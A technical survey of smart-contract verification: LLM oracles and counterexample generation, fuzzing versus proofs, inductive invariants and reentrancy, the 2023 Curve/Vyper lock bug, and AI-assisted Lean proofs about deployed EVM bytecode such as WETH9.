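A language model can read a property in plain English, so nobody has to write it in a specification language. Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, whether properties of five kinds of contract were true (*LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, 2025). GPT-5 got 611 of 667 tasks right (92%), while GPT-4 got 63% right.

Certora could express 494 of the tasks. It got 375 right, raised 56 false alarms and missed 58 violations. On the same tasks, GPT-5 got 452 right, raised 18 false alarms and missed 24 violations. SolCMC could express 254 tasks and gave no answer on 48. It missed 14 violations, fewer than GPT-5's 19 on the same tasks. Certora missed violations much more often than in 2024. The new tasks may have been harder for it, since many depended on details such as callbacks and unexpected payments of ether.

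These results show that GPT-5 is a useful reviewer, but its answers are not proofs. Certora's documentation lists many of the tool's simplifications, so a user can check whether a contract depends on them. GPT-5's mistakes are less predictable, because it handled overflows and unexpected payments correctly in most tasks and wrongly in others.

GPT-5 was also good at finding specifications that didn't match their descriptions. Bartoletti and colleagues gave it 72 properties from Certora's audits of two projects, Safe and infiniFi. In 12 cases its answer differed from Certora's because the English description didn't match the formal rule. For example, one used "<" and the other "≤". In six more cases the answers differed because Certora had checked a modified contract with one type of call disabled, and the reports didn't mention the modification. GPT-5 made four mistakes with numbers in scientific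 notation and missed three violations.

### Language models that build a violation

A model's answer that a property is false is easier to trust if it comes with an attack that someone can run. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) uses GPT-5 to produce such attacks. The user writes a test in Solidity that leaves some contracts, transactions and numbers blank. The model fills in the blanks, and the system runs the test. If the test shows a violation, the property is certainly false. Otherwise the system gives the error to the model, which may try again.

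One of the properties, that a withdrawal from a bank contract never changes another user's credit, is false. The withdrawal function reduces only the caller's credit, but it then sends ether to the caller, which may be a contract with its own code. GPT-5 wrote a caller that forwards the ether to a second contract, which deposits it in the bank during the withdrawal and so gains credit. Certora had reported the property as true. SolCMC gave no answer with Z3, and with Eldarica it rejected the property without giving a counterexample.

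Neuroforger found 48 of the 52 violations it could feasibly demonstrate, and it reported none for the 57 properties that were true. The researchers left out one more violation because it needed 2^256 − 1 calls. A person still had to check that the model had filled in the blanks as allowed. All the tasks used versions of one small bank.

Four of the 61 properties for which Neuroforger found no attack were false, so finding no attack does not prove that a property holds. Neuroforger can complement a prover by testing whether a suspected violation is real, while the prover searches for a proof that no violation exists.

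### Proof or fuzzing

The security company Trail of Bits argues that most projects should start with fuzzing, which runs the contract on many generated inputs. Its *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) says that proofs of complex contracts often cover less than they seem to. The user may have to simplify the code, limit its loops or write summaries in an extra language, and the solver may still time out. For example, Runtime Verification proved a pseudocode version of Ethereum's deposit contract, although the company later verified the compiled bytecode too, which weakens the example.

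Trail of Bits then used its fuzzer, Echidna, to look for two well-known bugs that Certora's tool had discovered. One was in MakerDAO's live code for four years and could break the rule that all debts add up to the number of DAI tokens. The other was in Compound, a lending platform, where an 8-bit mask on a 16-bit list made the contract overlook some of a borrower's collateral. Echidna found the first in less than a minute and the second within minutes on an ordinary laptop.

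This shows that a fuzzer can find such bugs when it has the right rule. But Trail of Bits already knew which rules the contracts broke, and two cases can't show how often fuzzing would miss a bug. The company also sells fuzzing services. It says that writing good invariants is 80% of the work, which applies equally to proofs.

Better evidence for fuzzing comes from Dexter, an exchange on the Tezos blockchain. Another team had formally verified its individual functions, but Milo and colleagues showed that random sequences of calls reveal a bug in an early version. A user who sold 14 tokens and then 16 would have received 5 tez (the blockchain's currency) each time, but selling all 30 at once would have brought only 9. The developers had fixed the bug before launch. Milo and colleagues also tested the Basic Attention Token's crowdsale contract, which several audits had covered, and found that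 it violated four of their five safety rules.

People who verify contracts reply that nobody can test every attack. *Preventing Unknown Attacks in DeFi* (Sagiv, 2024) describes proofs for Morpho, EigenLayer and Safe that allow an attacker to call the contracts in any way. This is an advantage when a bug depends on a rare input. Suppose a contract forgets to charge a fee when 3n + 7 = 10^15. A solver can calculate n = 333,333,333,333,331 at once, but a random 256-bit number has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching it. However, a proof covers an unknown attack only if the attack breaks a rule that someone has written down and the tool's assumptions about calls and loops are true.

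Formal verification is a better choice than fuzzing for a token or a simple vault. The code is short, most of its arithmetic is addition and subtraction, and a proof can cover inputs that a fuzzer would never try. One rule is enough to expose the bZx bug. Fuzzing is the better start for a large lending platform whose code changes every week and whose interest calculations make solvers time out. Once the fuzzer stops finding violations, the team can prove the same rules for the parts a solver can handle, such as the records of deposits and debts.

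## Proving rules that must hold after every transaction

A contract keeps its storage between transactions, so the result of a call can depend on every earlier call. Whether Alice can withdraw 5 tokens today, for example, can depend on all the deposits, withdrawals and transfers since someone deployed the contract. These sequences of calls can have any length, so no tool can check them all one by one.

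### Induction over histories

Verifiers use induction instead. They first show that the rule holds once the constructor, the function that sets up the contract, has finished. They then show that if the rule holds before a call to any function, with any input, it also holds afterwards. Certora's *Invariants*, a page of the company's reference manual, explains why this is enough. Let P(n) mean that the rule holds after the constructor and any n calls. The first step proves P(0) and the second proves that P(n) implies P(n + 1), so the rule holds after any number of calls. A contract with six functions needs seven checks, one for the constructor and one for each function.

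The second check considers every starting state that satisfies the rule, including states the contract can never reach. It can therefore fail even if the rule is true. Take a contract that lets users deposit and withdraw tokens and records the total. The rule "no balance exceeds the total" is true, but the solver can return this counterexample:

| | First balance | Second balance | Total | Does the rule hold? |
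|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| After the first user withdraws 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | No |

The contract can never reach the starting state, because the total would be 10 if two balances were 5. But the rule doesn't exclude that state, so the proof fails. The rule is true but not inductive. It still works well as a fuzzing test, because a fuzzer starts from a newly deployed contract and only tests states that the contract can reach. Trail of Bits' *The call for invariant-driven development* (2025) includes this rule among the company's fuzzing tests for tokens.

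Repairing the proof requires a stronger rule. Certora's *Tracking Sums* includes the rule that no two balances together exceed the total, which excludes the state above. But three balances of 2 with a total of 4 satisfy this rule. If one user then withdraws 2, the other two balances still add up to 4 while the total falls to 2, which breaks the rule. A rule about any three balances would fail in the same way with four users.

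Every transaction preserves the rule "the total equals the sum of all balances". A deposit of n raises both sides by n, a withdrawal lowers both by n, and a transfer changes neither. Because no balance is negative, no single balance can exceed the sum, so the original rule follows.

That last step is obvious to a person but awkward for a solver. A contract can hold data for up to 2^160 users, and *Summing Up Smart Transitions* (Elad, Rain and colleagues, 2021) had to extend first-order logic to express a sum over an unlimited number of accounts. Certora's running total avoids the need to express that sum by recording only changes. But the solver may then consider an impossible state, such as a running total of 5 with a single balance of 7, unless the user adds the fact that no balance can exceed the sum.

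### Finding the stronger rule

Checking a proposed rule is mostly mechanical, but finding one takes insight. Someone has to recognise that the contract can't reach the state in the counterexample and work out why.

A Certora tutorial, also titled *Invariants*, uses the example of a contract that manages teams. A team whose leader is "address 0" doesn't exist, and the rule is that such a team has no players. The proof fails because the solver starts with address 0 as a member of an existing team. A leader may transfer leadership to any member, so the leader can transfer it to address 0. The team then counts as nonexistent, but the old leader still belongs to it. The missing rule is that address 0 is never in a team. The tool can prove this separately and then use it in the first proof.

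The proofs of two rules may each assume the other rule. This avoids circularity because each proof assumes the other rule only for the state before the call, and the constructor establishes both. But if the tool fails to prove one rule, the proof of the other can't be relied on.

Programs can suggest candidate rules. *Safety Verification of Declarative Smart Contracts* (2022) describes a tool, DCV, that combines conditions from the contract's own code and tries the combinations until one makes the proof work. Suppose a contract declares a winner only if its variable `hasWinner` is false. To prove that there is never more than one winner, we also need the rule that `hasWinner` is true once anyone has won. Both conditions already appear in the code, so a search can find the rule. *Automated Invariant Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2024) describes a method that finds patterns that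 held throughout a contract's past transactions, then tries to prove them. The proof is necessary since a pattern may have held only because nobody had attacked the contract yet.

Tools can also accept a false rule. Certora's manual describes a contract that stores a list of numbers, with the rule that every number in the list is 0. Anyone can break the rule by adding a 2, yet Certora's Prover accepts it. Before the 2 is added, its position in the list doesn't exist, so reading that position fails, and the Prover discards the case instead of reporting it.

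### When the contract calls unknown code

So far each call has run from start to finish without interruption. A contract that sends ether to another contract, however, also runs that contract's code. Consider a pool that holds 10 ether and owes 1 to an attacker and 9 to other users:

```
withdraw():
    b := credit[caller]
    cancel the call if b = 0
    send b ether to the caller
    credit[caller] := 0
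```

The invariant is that total credits never exceed the ether in the pool. If the recipient's code does nothing, a withdrawal of 1 ether leaves 9 ether in the pool and 9 in credits, so the invariant holds. But the attacker's code calls `withdraw` again as soon as it receives the ether, before the pool has reached the last line.

| Moment | Ether in the pool | Attacker's credit | All credits |
|---|---|---|---|
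| Before the attack | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| After the first payment | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| After the second payment | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| After the tenth payment | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| After all ten calls have finished | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The attacker leaves with 10 ether, and the other users still have 9 ether in credits, but the pool is empty. The invariant is false after the first payment, when the pool holds 9 ether and the credits total 10. The induction covers only calls that start when the invariant is true, so it doesn't cover the second call to `withdraw`.

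Certora therefore distinguishes between weak invariants, which must hold when no function is running, and strong ones, which must also hold whenever the contract calls unknown code. For the pool, the tool must check the invariant after the ether has left but before the recipient's code runs.

Swapping the last two lines of `withdraw` fixes the problem. The attacker's credit drops to 0 first, which leaves the pool with 10 ether and total credits of 9. The payment then reduces the ether to 9, so the invariant holds when the attacker's code starts. If that code calls `withdraw` again, the credit is 0 and the pool cancels the call.

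A proof must also allow for a contract being called again before its first call finishes. *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny* (Cassez, Fuller and Antón Quiles, 2022) does this for a token contract that notifies the recipient of each transfer. It replaces the notification with a procedure that may call any of the token's functions with any input, then make further outside calls. Every call uses some gas, so the nesting must end. Dafny can therefore prove, by induction on the remaining gas, that the recorded total always equals the sum of the balances. The proof fails if the notification comes before the line that reduces the sender's balance.

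Cassez and colleagues don't prove that their procedure covers every possible callback. The code in their paper also needs the condition that the sender and receiver differ. Without this condition, a self-transfer destroys tokens, whereas the bZx bug created them.

### Locks

Some contracts can't finish their updates before calling other contracts, so they use a lock. Each function cancels any call made while the lock is set. In the pool, `withdraw` would set the lock, send the ether, reduce the credit and release the lock. The invariant then becomes "if the lock is not set, the credits don't exceed the ether". This is true during the payment because the lock is set. To finish the proof, we also need to know that the credits didn't change while the attacker's code ran.

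*Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (Bräm, Eilers and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a rule that any function that starts with the lock closed must leave the contract's state as it found it. Outside code can change the state only by calling complete functions, so no number of callbacks can change it while the lock is closed. The paper's tool, 2vyper, also checks rules for each stretch of code between outside calls. In an auction, for example, no stretch changes the flag `ended` from true to false, so once the flag is true, it stays true during a payment, even without a lock.

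Both arguments depend on other contracts being unable to write to a contract's storage. The exception is an instruction called delegatecall, which runs another contract's code on the caller's own storage. If that code is unknown, it could change anything in that storage, so almost no invariant can be proved.

A lock protects only the functions that check it. Suppose the pool also has a function that moves credit to another account without checking the lock. During the payment, the attacker uses it to move the credit of 1 to an accomplice. The pool then sets the attacker's credit to 0, but it is already 0, and the accomplice withdraws another ether. Joshi and Golab (2026), in *Decoupling Reentrancy Protection from Smart Contract Implementation Logic*, call this cross-function reentrancy. They also describe read-only reentrancy, in which a second contract reads the pool's half-updated records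 and pays out too much. This can happen because functions that only read data often don't check the lock.

Joshi and Golab put the lock in a separate contract that receives every call first. Several contracts can share this lock. In their tests on 70 vulnerable contracts, the design had a 40% higher success rate than existing defences. These results are evidence that it works on known kinds of attack, but not a proof. A proof about a lock in source code also depends on the compiler translating the lock correctly. In 2023, a compiler failed to do this for several pools on the exchange Curve.

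The best-known reentrancy attack is the one on The DAO in June 2016. Its `splitDAO` function paid out ether before reducing the user's balance, and the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $60 million. Most of the Ethereum community agreed to a one-off change that undid the theft, and those who refused continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic.

Iskander (2026), in *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense*, uses Lean to prove that a reentrancy attack works on a model of The DAO and that a lock prevents reentrancy in a model of the lending platform Compound. A third proof distinguishes the safe order of steps in Aave, another lending platform, from a version with a deliberate mistake. Lean checked all thirteen theorems, but they concern hand-written models, and nobody has proved that the models match the deployed contracts.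 The final theorem only joins the three earlier results with "and", although Iskander presents it as showing that the defence carries over between platforms. The work is therefore better evidence about the lock's design than about the safety of Compound or Aave.

### Rules that span several contracts

Many applications consist of several contracts. Bräm and colleagues describe an auction that takes bids in tokens, which a separate contract records. The auction must hold enough tokens to cover the highest bid and all refunds it owes earlier bidders. This rule depends on both contracts, so a proof about the auction's code alone can't establish it.

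The token contract may, for instance, have a function that lets anyone take anyone else's tokens. A thief could then empty the auction's account without calling the auction, even if the auction's own code is correct. The researchers therefore add a condition to the token's interface (the list of functions it must provide) that only the owner of a balance can reduce it. Every function in the token contract has to satisfy this condition, even those the interface doesn't list.

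A token can also break the rule briefly during a transfer. Suppose the auction has 10 tokens, with a highest bid of 4 and refunds of 3 each for Ann and Bob. Ann asks for her refund. The token contract sets the auction's balance to 0, calls Bob's contract, and then sets the balance to 7. While the balance is 0, Bob's contract calls an auction function that shares out spare tokens among earlier bidders. The function calculates 0 − 3 − 4 = −7 spare tokens and reduces what the auction owes them. The transfer would still satisfy its postcondition, because the final balances are right. A sound method has to reject this token, so it must also check what other contracts can read partway through the transfer.

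Once the auction and the token have both passed, other contracts can remain unverified, and the auction's developers can use any token that satisfies the interface's conditions. But the tool has to check every contract that can affect the rule. Certora's manual warns about a contract that keeps a copy of a token's total supply. If the tool checks only that contract's functions, it will accept the rule that the two numbers match, although the token can change its supply without updating the copy. Proofs about the contracts also can't show that a price they receive from outside is right.

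### What users can eventually do

An invariant can show that a pool never owes more than it holds, but not that users can withdraw their money. That requires a rule of the form "in every reachable state, there is a transaction that pays the user". The Certora Prover can't express this in general, because its rules cover all transactions and can't state that a suitable one exists.

*KindHML* (Bartoletti, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that proved, for a simple bank contract, that any user can withdraw any amount up to their credit with a single transaction. The proof took about eleven minutes. The tool gave the right answer on all 31 tasks with listed results, and it found each violation in less than half a second. Its counterexamples start from a new contract, so they show a sequence of transactions that can actually lead to the violation.

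The exact wording of such a rule matters. In one of the test contracts, a player can collect a bet if a rate set by a price oracle is above 100. KindHML proved that once a player has joined, it is always possible to empty the contract in at most two transactions, because the oracle can raise the rate and the player can then collect. So the money isn't stuck. But KindHML also proved that the oracle can always block the player by lowering the rate just before the player's transaction, so the player can't get the money without the oracle's cooperation.

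Proving that an owner can withdraw within two steps also doesn't prove that they will eventually withdraw. Another test contract is a vault whose owner must request a withdrawal, wait, and then complete it. Anyone with the recovery key can cancel the request during the wait. From the idle state, two transactions are enough to empty the vault, but someone with the key could cancel every request forever. To prove that the owner eventually gets the money, we would have to assume that the cancellations stop. KindHML can't express "eventually" without setting a fixed number of steps. The researchers point to SmartPulse, an earlier tool that can, provided the user writes down such assumptions.

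KindHML also handles only one contract at a time, does not support loops, and assumes that sending ether never fails or triggers a callback. A bank contract that pays before updating its records could therefore pass verification and still lose its money. KindHML stores a separate number for each address, so a proof covers a fixed set of addresses rather than any number of users.

### Threads

Contracts are simpler than most software in that each transaction runs alone, and other code can interrupt it only where the contract makes a call. In a program with threads, another thread may run between any two steps.

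Suppose two threads each add 10 to a balance of 100. Each thread reads the balance and then writes the new value, so the four steps can run in six possible orders. In two of them, one thread finishes before the other starts, and the balance ends at 120. In the other four, both threads read 100 and write 110, so one deposit is lost. Two threads with ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders.

In 1976 Susan Owicki and David Gries showed that one can prove a concurrent program correct without going through every order in which its threads' steps could run. One proves each thread separately, then checks that no step of one thread makes false any statement that another's proof relies on. For two threads with ten steps each and a statement before each step, this takes 10 × 10 checks in each direction, or 200 in total. The difficulty is finding statements that stay true when the other thread runs.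 For example, if one thread's proof relies on the balance being unchanged since that thread read it, a deposit by the other thread makes that statement false.

Locks reduce the work further. If each thread holds the same lock for all ten steps, only two orders remain. As in the proof for the pool, we can then assume the invariant holds when a thread takes the lock. The thread may break the invariant while holding the lock but must restore it before releasing the lock. But locks can also make threads wait forever, as when one thread holds lock A and waits for B while another holds B and waits for A. The invariant can stay true throughout, so proving it would not reveal this problem. A separate proof has to show that the program never reaches a state in which all its threads are waiting for each other.

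Ownership types let a compiler do some of this checking. In the programming language Rust, each value has one owner, and the compiler normally rejects a program if one thread could change data while another is using it. A verifier can then treat most code as if it ran alone. Bräm and colleagues note that their method also works for languages that keep data private in a similar way, such as Swift, which has objects called actors whose data only their own code can change.

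Ownership doesn't ensure the steps are in the right order, though. A Rust program could lock the pool's records, read a credit of 1, release the lock, pay 1, and lock the records again to set the credit to 0. Two threads doing this could both pay the same credit, and the compiler would accept the program. Rust also lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to bypass some of its checks, and that code needs its own proof.

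### Databases and networks

Databases handle interleaving with isolation levels. At the strictest level, serializable, the result is always the same as if the transactions had run one at a time, so induction over transactions works as it does for a contract. Weaker levels are often faster but allow more outcomes. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads a fixed copy of the data, and if two transactions change the same record, the database cancels one of them.

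Suppose a customer has two accounts with $50 each, and the bank allows one account to go negative as long as the two together don't. Two transactions each withdraw $100, one from each account. Both read a combined balance of $100 and go ahead, which leaves −$50 in each account. Snapshot isolation allows this because the transactions change different records. A proof that assumes serializable transactions doesn't apply if the database runs at a weaker isolation level, as PostgreSQL does by default.

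On a network, messages can get lost, arrive twice or arrive out of order. If a shop asks a bank to make a payment and gets no answer, it can't tell whether the request or the reply went missing, so sending the request again might pay twice. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank ignore numbers it has already processed. The invariant "the bank has made each payment at most once" then holds however often a message arrives.

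The payment might still never happen, because the network might lose every message. More generally, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic method can guarantee that a group of machines will eventually agree on a value if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash. Designers therefore often prove safety for all possible delays, but prove progress only by assuming that messages eventually start arriving within some time limit.

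Such assumptions make a proof possible, but someone has to check them against the real system. The bank's invariant, for example, assumes that the disk keeps every payment number it has confirmed as saved. If the disk loses one in a power cut, a repeated message can make the bank pay twice.

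## Proving the code that was actually deployed

On July 30, 2023, attackers drained four pools on the exchange Curve. The pools' programmers had put the same lock on every function that moved money, but the compiler had translated the lock incorrectly into the bytecode that the blockchain runs. Verifying the source code would not have revealed the error.

### How one lock became several

The programmers used Vyper, a contract language that resembles Python. Writing `@nonreentrant('lock')` above several functions makes the compiler protect them all with one lock, which occupies one slot of the contract's storage. Compiler versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 instead gave each function its own slot. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows decompiled code in which `add_liquidity` checks slot 0 and `remove_liquidity` checks slot 2, so locking one leaves the other open.

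*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) reproduced the attack on the bytecode behind three of the four pools. In this test, the attacker holds all 2,000 pool tokens, each a claim to a share of the pool's assets.

| Step | Recorded supply | Attacker's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `remove_liquidity` reads the supply and sends the attacker ether | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The attacker's code calls `add_liquidity`, whose lock is free | 2,106 | 2,106 |
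| `remove_liquidity` resumes and destroys 200 tokens | 1,800 | 1,906 |

The last step records the supply as 2,000 − 200 = 1,800 because the function read the supply before it sent the ether. The attacker then has 1,906 tokens out of a recorded 1,800, a claim to more than the whole pool. In the real attacks, the three pools lost about $37 million.

The Vyper team traces the bug to a series of repairs in 2021. Older compilers kept a table of lock names and reused the slot when a name came up again. While the developers were reorganising how the compiler assigns slots, version 0.2.14 began to put locks in the same slots as ordinary variables, and in one contract the lock shared a slot with the management fee. The repair in version 0.2.15 moved the locks elsewhere but dropped the check for names already in the table. No test had one locked function call another with the same lock, so the mistake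 lasted four months. The developers fixed it in version 0.3.1 and added the missing test. But they didn't realise that contracts already on the blockchain were in danger, and nobody warned the teams that ran them.

### Three ways across the gap

One solution is a verified compiler, which comes with a proof that the compiled program always behaves like the source code. CompCert is one for C. The proof is done once, so programmers get the guarantee without extra work, but only for that language and compiler.

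In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) say they know of no fully verified compiler for an EVM language. DeepSEA, an early attempt, allows only a few kinds of loop, and its developers list some of its proofs as incomplete. Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* describes Solidus as a compiler from Solidity and Yul (an intermediate language) to bytecode, with a Lean theorem that it is correct. But according to Baek, the theorem covers only the translation from Yul to bytecode, so anyone who writes Solidity must still trust the ordinary compiler to translate it to Yul. Paradigm runs a contest to make the compiled contracts cheaper, and accepts any change that leaves the theorem provable. Checking optimizations this way is a real advantage of verified compilers, since optimizations are a common source of compiler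 bugs. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* proposes that AI write the tedious proofs.

The second approach checks each translation the compiler makes instead of proving the compiler itself correct. Suppose an optimizer deletes the two instructions "push 0" and "add". A checker can confirm that the code leaves the same stack with and without them, whatever was on the stack before. Albert, Genaim and colleagues, in *Formally Verified EVM Block-Optimizations*, use Coq to prove such changes correct in stretches of bytecode without jumps. *A layered certifying compiler architecture* describes a checker for Plinth, a contract language already in use. The checker's developers could build it largely independently of the compiler, which was still changing. However, a checker covers only the stages it is applied to. One that compared bytecode before and after optimization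 would have missed the Vyper bug, because the compiler had already assigned the wrong slots before optimization began.

The third approach is to prove properties of the bytecode directly, regardless of how it was produced. This works for old contracts and handwritten assembly. The proofs are long because bytecode has no named variables, types or functions. Baek's proof for WETH9, a contract discussed below, has about five lines of Lean per byte. But deployed bytecode normally never changes, so nobody has to redo the proof for each new version.

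### A model of the machine and a reading of the bytes

Baek asks six questions about any proof of this kind: whether it concerns the code that runs, what it assumes, whether someone wrote the code with a verifier in mind, whether the model of the machine is complete, whether the theorem matters to users, and whether it shows that the contract works. At least one other project had answered each question well, but Baek knows of none that had answered all six.

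A proof about bytes needs an exact description of what they do. Baek uses Jaune, a Lean model of the EVM and of the rules for processing a block, including the gas cost of every instruction. Jaune can also run as a program, so Baek tested it on Ethereum's official tests. It passed all 34,205 cases that involve only the four versions of the rules in force on the main network since May 2025, but it remains part of the trusted base.

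The next difficulty is that bytecode has no visible structure. In hexadecimal notation, the bytes `60 42 56` push the number 42 onto the stack and then jump to position 42. The jump instruction, `56`, doesn't contain its destination, so we can follow the code only if we know what is on the stack. The same byte can also be data, as in `60 56`, which pushes the number 56.

A Python program works out this structure and records it in a certificate, which lists the instructions, what is known about the stack, and each jump's destination. A function in Lean then compares the certificate with the bytes and rejects it if any instruction or destination is wrong. Mistakes in the Python program therefore can't lead to false theorems. Baek proved that every successful run of the bytes is also a run of the program in the certificate, so safety properties of that program hold for the bytes. A converse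 theorem does the same for liveness properties. The method doesn't work for contracts that calculate a jump's destination in a way the checker can't follow.

Baek applied it to eight pieces of deployed code:

| Code | Bytes | Source and year of deployment | Main result, under stated premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| WETH9 | 3,124 | Solidity, 2017 | Ether backs the balances, and holders can withdraw |
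| Deposit contract for Ethereum's validators | 6,358 | Solidity, 2020 | Storage records exactly the deposits made, in order |
| Curve's 3Crv token | 2,276 | Vyper, 2020 | The supply equals the sum of the balances |
| Uniswap V2 pair | 11,293 | Solidity, 2020 | Storage always matches a model of the source code |
| Withdrawal-request contract (EIP-7002) | 504 | Assembly, 2025 | Requests leave the queue in order, and none is lost |
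| Lido's CircuitBreaker | 4,584 | Solidity, 2026 | Its register stays consistent |
| Curve pool, fixed | 18,320 | Vyper, 2023 | The lock prevents reentrancy |
| Curve pool, vulnerable | 17,535 | Vyper, 2021 | Reentrancy corrupts the records |

The fixed Curve pool protects seven functions with a lock, and five of them change its records. Baek proved that while one of these five holds the lock, no new call can enter any of the seven. Baek also tried the attack on this version, and the callback to `add_liquidity` failed because the lock was held. This run satisfies all the theorem's premises, so the proof isn't vacuous.

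### Withdrawing ether from WETH9

The WETH9 contract issues a token, WETH, in exchange for an equal amount of ether, and a withdrawal reverses the exchange. In October 2026 it held about 2.16 million ether. Baek's main theorem about it is that a holder can withdraw any amount up to their balance if five groups of premises hold.

| Premises about | What they require |
|---|---|
| The history | All blocks are valid under the four versions of the rules. Other contracts may call WETH9 in any way. |
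| The starting point | WETH9's code is in place, its storage has no unknown entries, and the known balances add up to no more than its ether. |
| Hashes | No two storage entries that the history touches share a slot. |
| The holder | The account has no code of its own, and its balance is among the known entries. |
| The transaction | The signature, amount, funds and gas limit are in order, and there is room in the block. |

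If so, Ethereum's rules accept the transaction, the holder's WETH balance falls by w, WETH9 pays out w, and no other storage changes. The theorem also gives the gas used. For any w above zero, it is

gas = 21,000 + 4 × (zero bytes of input) + 16 × (other bytes of input) + 13,940,

minus 4,800 if the withdrawal empties the balance.

Suppose someone withdraws their entire balance of one wei, the smallest unit of ether. The input has 36 bytes, of which four identify the function and 32 give the amount. Five of the 36 bytes are nonzero.

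| Item | Gas |
|---|---|
| Basic fee for any transaction | 21,000 |
| Input: 31 × 4 + 5 × 16 | 204 |
| Fixed cost of the instructions | 2,040 |
| Reading the balance twice | 2,200 |
| Writing the new balance | 2,900 |
| Sending the ether | 6,800 |
| Total before the refund | 35,144 |
| Refund for clearing the slot | −4,800 |
| Gas used | 30,344 |

If the holder set the gas limit to 30,344, the transaction would run out of gas, because the refund comes only at the end. A limit of 35,144 doesn't satisfy the theorem either. When WETH9 sends the ether, the EVM sets aside 2,300 gas for the recipient, and an account without code returns all of it. The rest of the function can then use 1,489 of the returned gas, so the transaction needs another 2,300 − 1,489 = 811. A limit of 35,955 is therefore enough, though Baek didn't prove that it is the smallest that works.

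Baek compared the formula with what Ethereum charged. A search of 30,000 blocks from October 3 to 7, 2026, found 6,823 successful direct withdrawals. Baek excluded those with a different form of input, account or transaction, which left 3,780. For 32 of these, other activity in the same block obscured the starting balance. The remaining 3,748 receipts all matched exactly. This is strong evidence that Jaune's gas costs are right for this function, but it doesn't test the theorem's other premises. The search also couldn't find failed withdrawals.

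### Why safety is not enough

A version of WETH9 that reverted every call would preserve every invariant its storage already satisfied, but nobody could withdraw their ether. Users therefore also need liveness, a guarantee that withdrawals can succeed, which on Ethereum depends on gas. Baek's theorem accounts for this by calculating the exact amount of gas needed. It doesn't show that anyone will include the transaction in a block, and when the holder is itself a contract, it also assumes that the holder's code accepts the ether.

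Liveness matters even more for the withdrawal-request contract, through which people ask to withdraw the ether that validators have staked. At the end of every block, Ethereum's software calls this contract to collect up to 16 requests from its queue. If the call fails, the block is invalid. Baek proved that the call always succeeds, whatever is in the contract's storage, and uses at most 210,000 of the 30 million gas available. A request with 40 others ahead of it leaves the queue two blocks after the next collection.

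The natural rule that this contract always collects the specified fee turned out to be false. The official specification calculates the fee for a request with integers of any size, while the bytecode uses 256-bit numbers, which can wrap around. Two audits had already noted that the arithmetic could overflow, and Baek constructed a history in which a request pays less than the specified fee. The case is far from practical, since the payment is more than 10^47 times all the ether in existence, but it is still a counterexample to the rule.

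### Hashes without a false assumption

Contracts keep balances in storage slots whose positions are computed with the Keccak-256 hash function. WETH9 stores Alice's balance at the hash of her address and the number 3. If another entry had the same hash, writing to one would overwrite the other. If the amount that Bob allows Carol to spend shared a slot with Alice's balance, Bob could set that amount to 1,000 WETH, and Alice would have 1,000 WETH not backed by any ether.

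The easy solution is an axiom that no two inputs have the same hash, but this is false for Keccak-256, as it is for SHA-256. Baek quotes DeepSEA's designers, who use such an axiom, calling it "actually false, but 'true enough'". The axiom is harmless if a proof uses it only for slots that really are distinct. But a proof assistant can derive a contradiction from it, and then any statement, so someone has to check that no proof does this.

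Baek instead gives each theorem a premise about the slots it needs. For WETH9, each call adds five possible entries to a list, depending on the caller and the input. The premise is that no entries in the history collide. Anyone with the history can check this by calculating the hashes. For future transactions, the premise remains an assumption because there is no known shortcut for ruling out a hash collision in advance. The deposit and withdrawal-request contracts don't use hashed slots, so they need no such premise.

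One result, the theorem about CircuitBreaker's history, also assumes that there are no collisions among the entries for all 2^160 possible addresses. If Keccak-256 behaves like a random function, Baek estimates the chance that this assumption fails at about 2^−94 for each slot the contract has written. Baek calls this estimate a heuristic because nobody has proved that Keccak-256 does behave like one.

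### Fifteen days of proofs by AI

AI agents wrote the proofs between September 25 and October 9, 2026. The work came to 236,372 lines of Lean, about a tenth of them generated by scripts. Where the records name a model, it is usually Claude Opus 5.5. Baek set the goals, spent an estimated 60 to 75 hours on the project, and put its share of AI subscription fees at about $235. These figures leave out several months of earlier work on Jaune and other tools, so they don't show how much time and money the project would take from scratch.

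Baek reports that the main difficulty was making sure the theorems stated the right properties. One early family of theorems assumed that the contracts Ethereum calls in every block contain no byte that could be an instruction to call or create another contract. The withdrawal-request contract does contain such bytes, but as data, like the `56` in `60 56`. The assumption was therefore false on the main network, and the theorems didn't apply there.

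Another mistake concerned the Uniswap pair, which reads its balance from a token contract both before and after it pays a user. An early theorem matched each returned balance to its call by the call's content instead of its order, so it could confuse the two balances. If a user gave up 3,000 of 4,000 shares in a pair holding 4,001 tokens, the correct payment was 3,000 tokens, but the theorem also allowed a payment of 750, calculated from the final balance of 1,001. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid for the theorem as stated.

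To catch such problems, Baek proved counterexamples showing that important premises are necessary, and froze the wording of 758 statements so that nobody could weaken them unnoticed. But neither step can show that a statement is the one users need. Baek read the main theorems and some of the definitions behind them, with explanations from the agents, but did not trace every definition back to its foundations, which other people still need to do.

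The theorems also don't yet fully apply to most of the live contracts. WETH9 had been running for more than seven years when the first version of the rules that Jaune covers came into force, so the theorems apply to it only if its storage satisfies their starting premises at some point after that. Baek proved that a freshly deployed copy satisfies them. For the live contract, someone would have to list everything in its storage, because looking up the known entries can't show that there are no others. Baek explains how to do this for WETH9, the deposit contract, 3Crv and the Uniswap pair, but hasn't done it. For the withdrawal-request contract, data from public providers show that the storage was in the required state when the contract came into use. CircuitBreaker's current storage passed a scripted check on 29 addresses.

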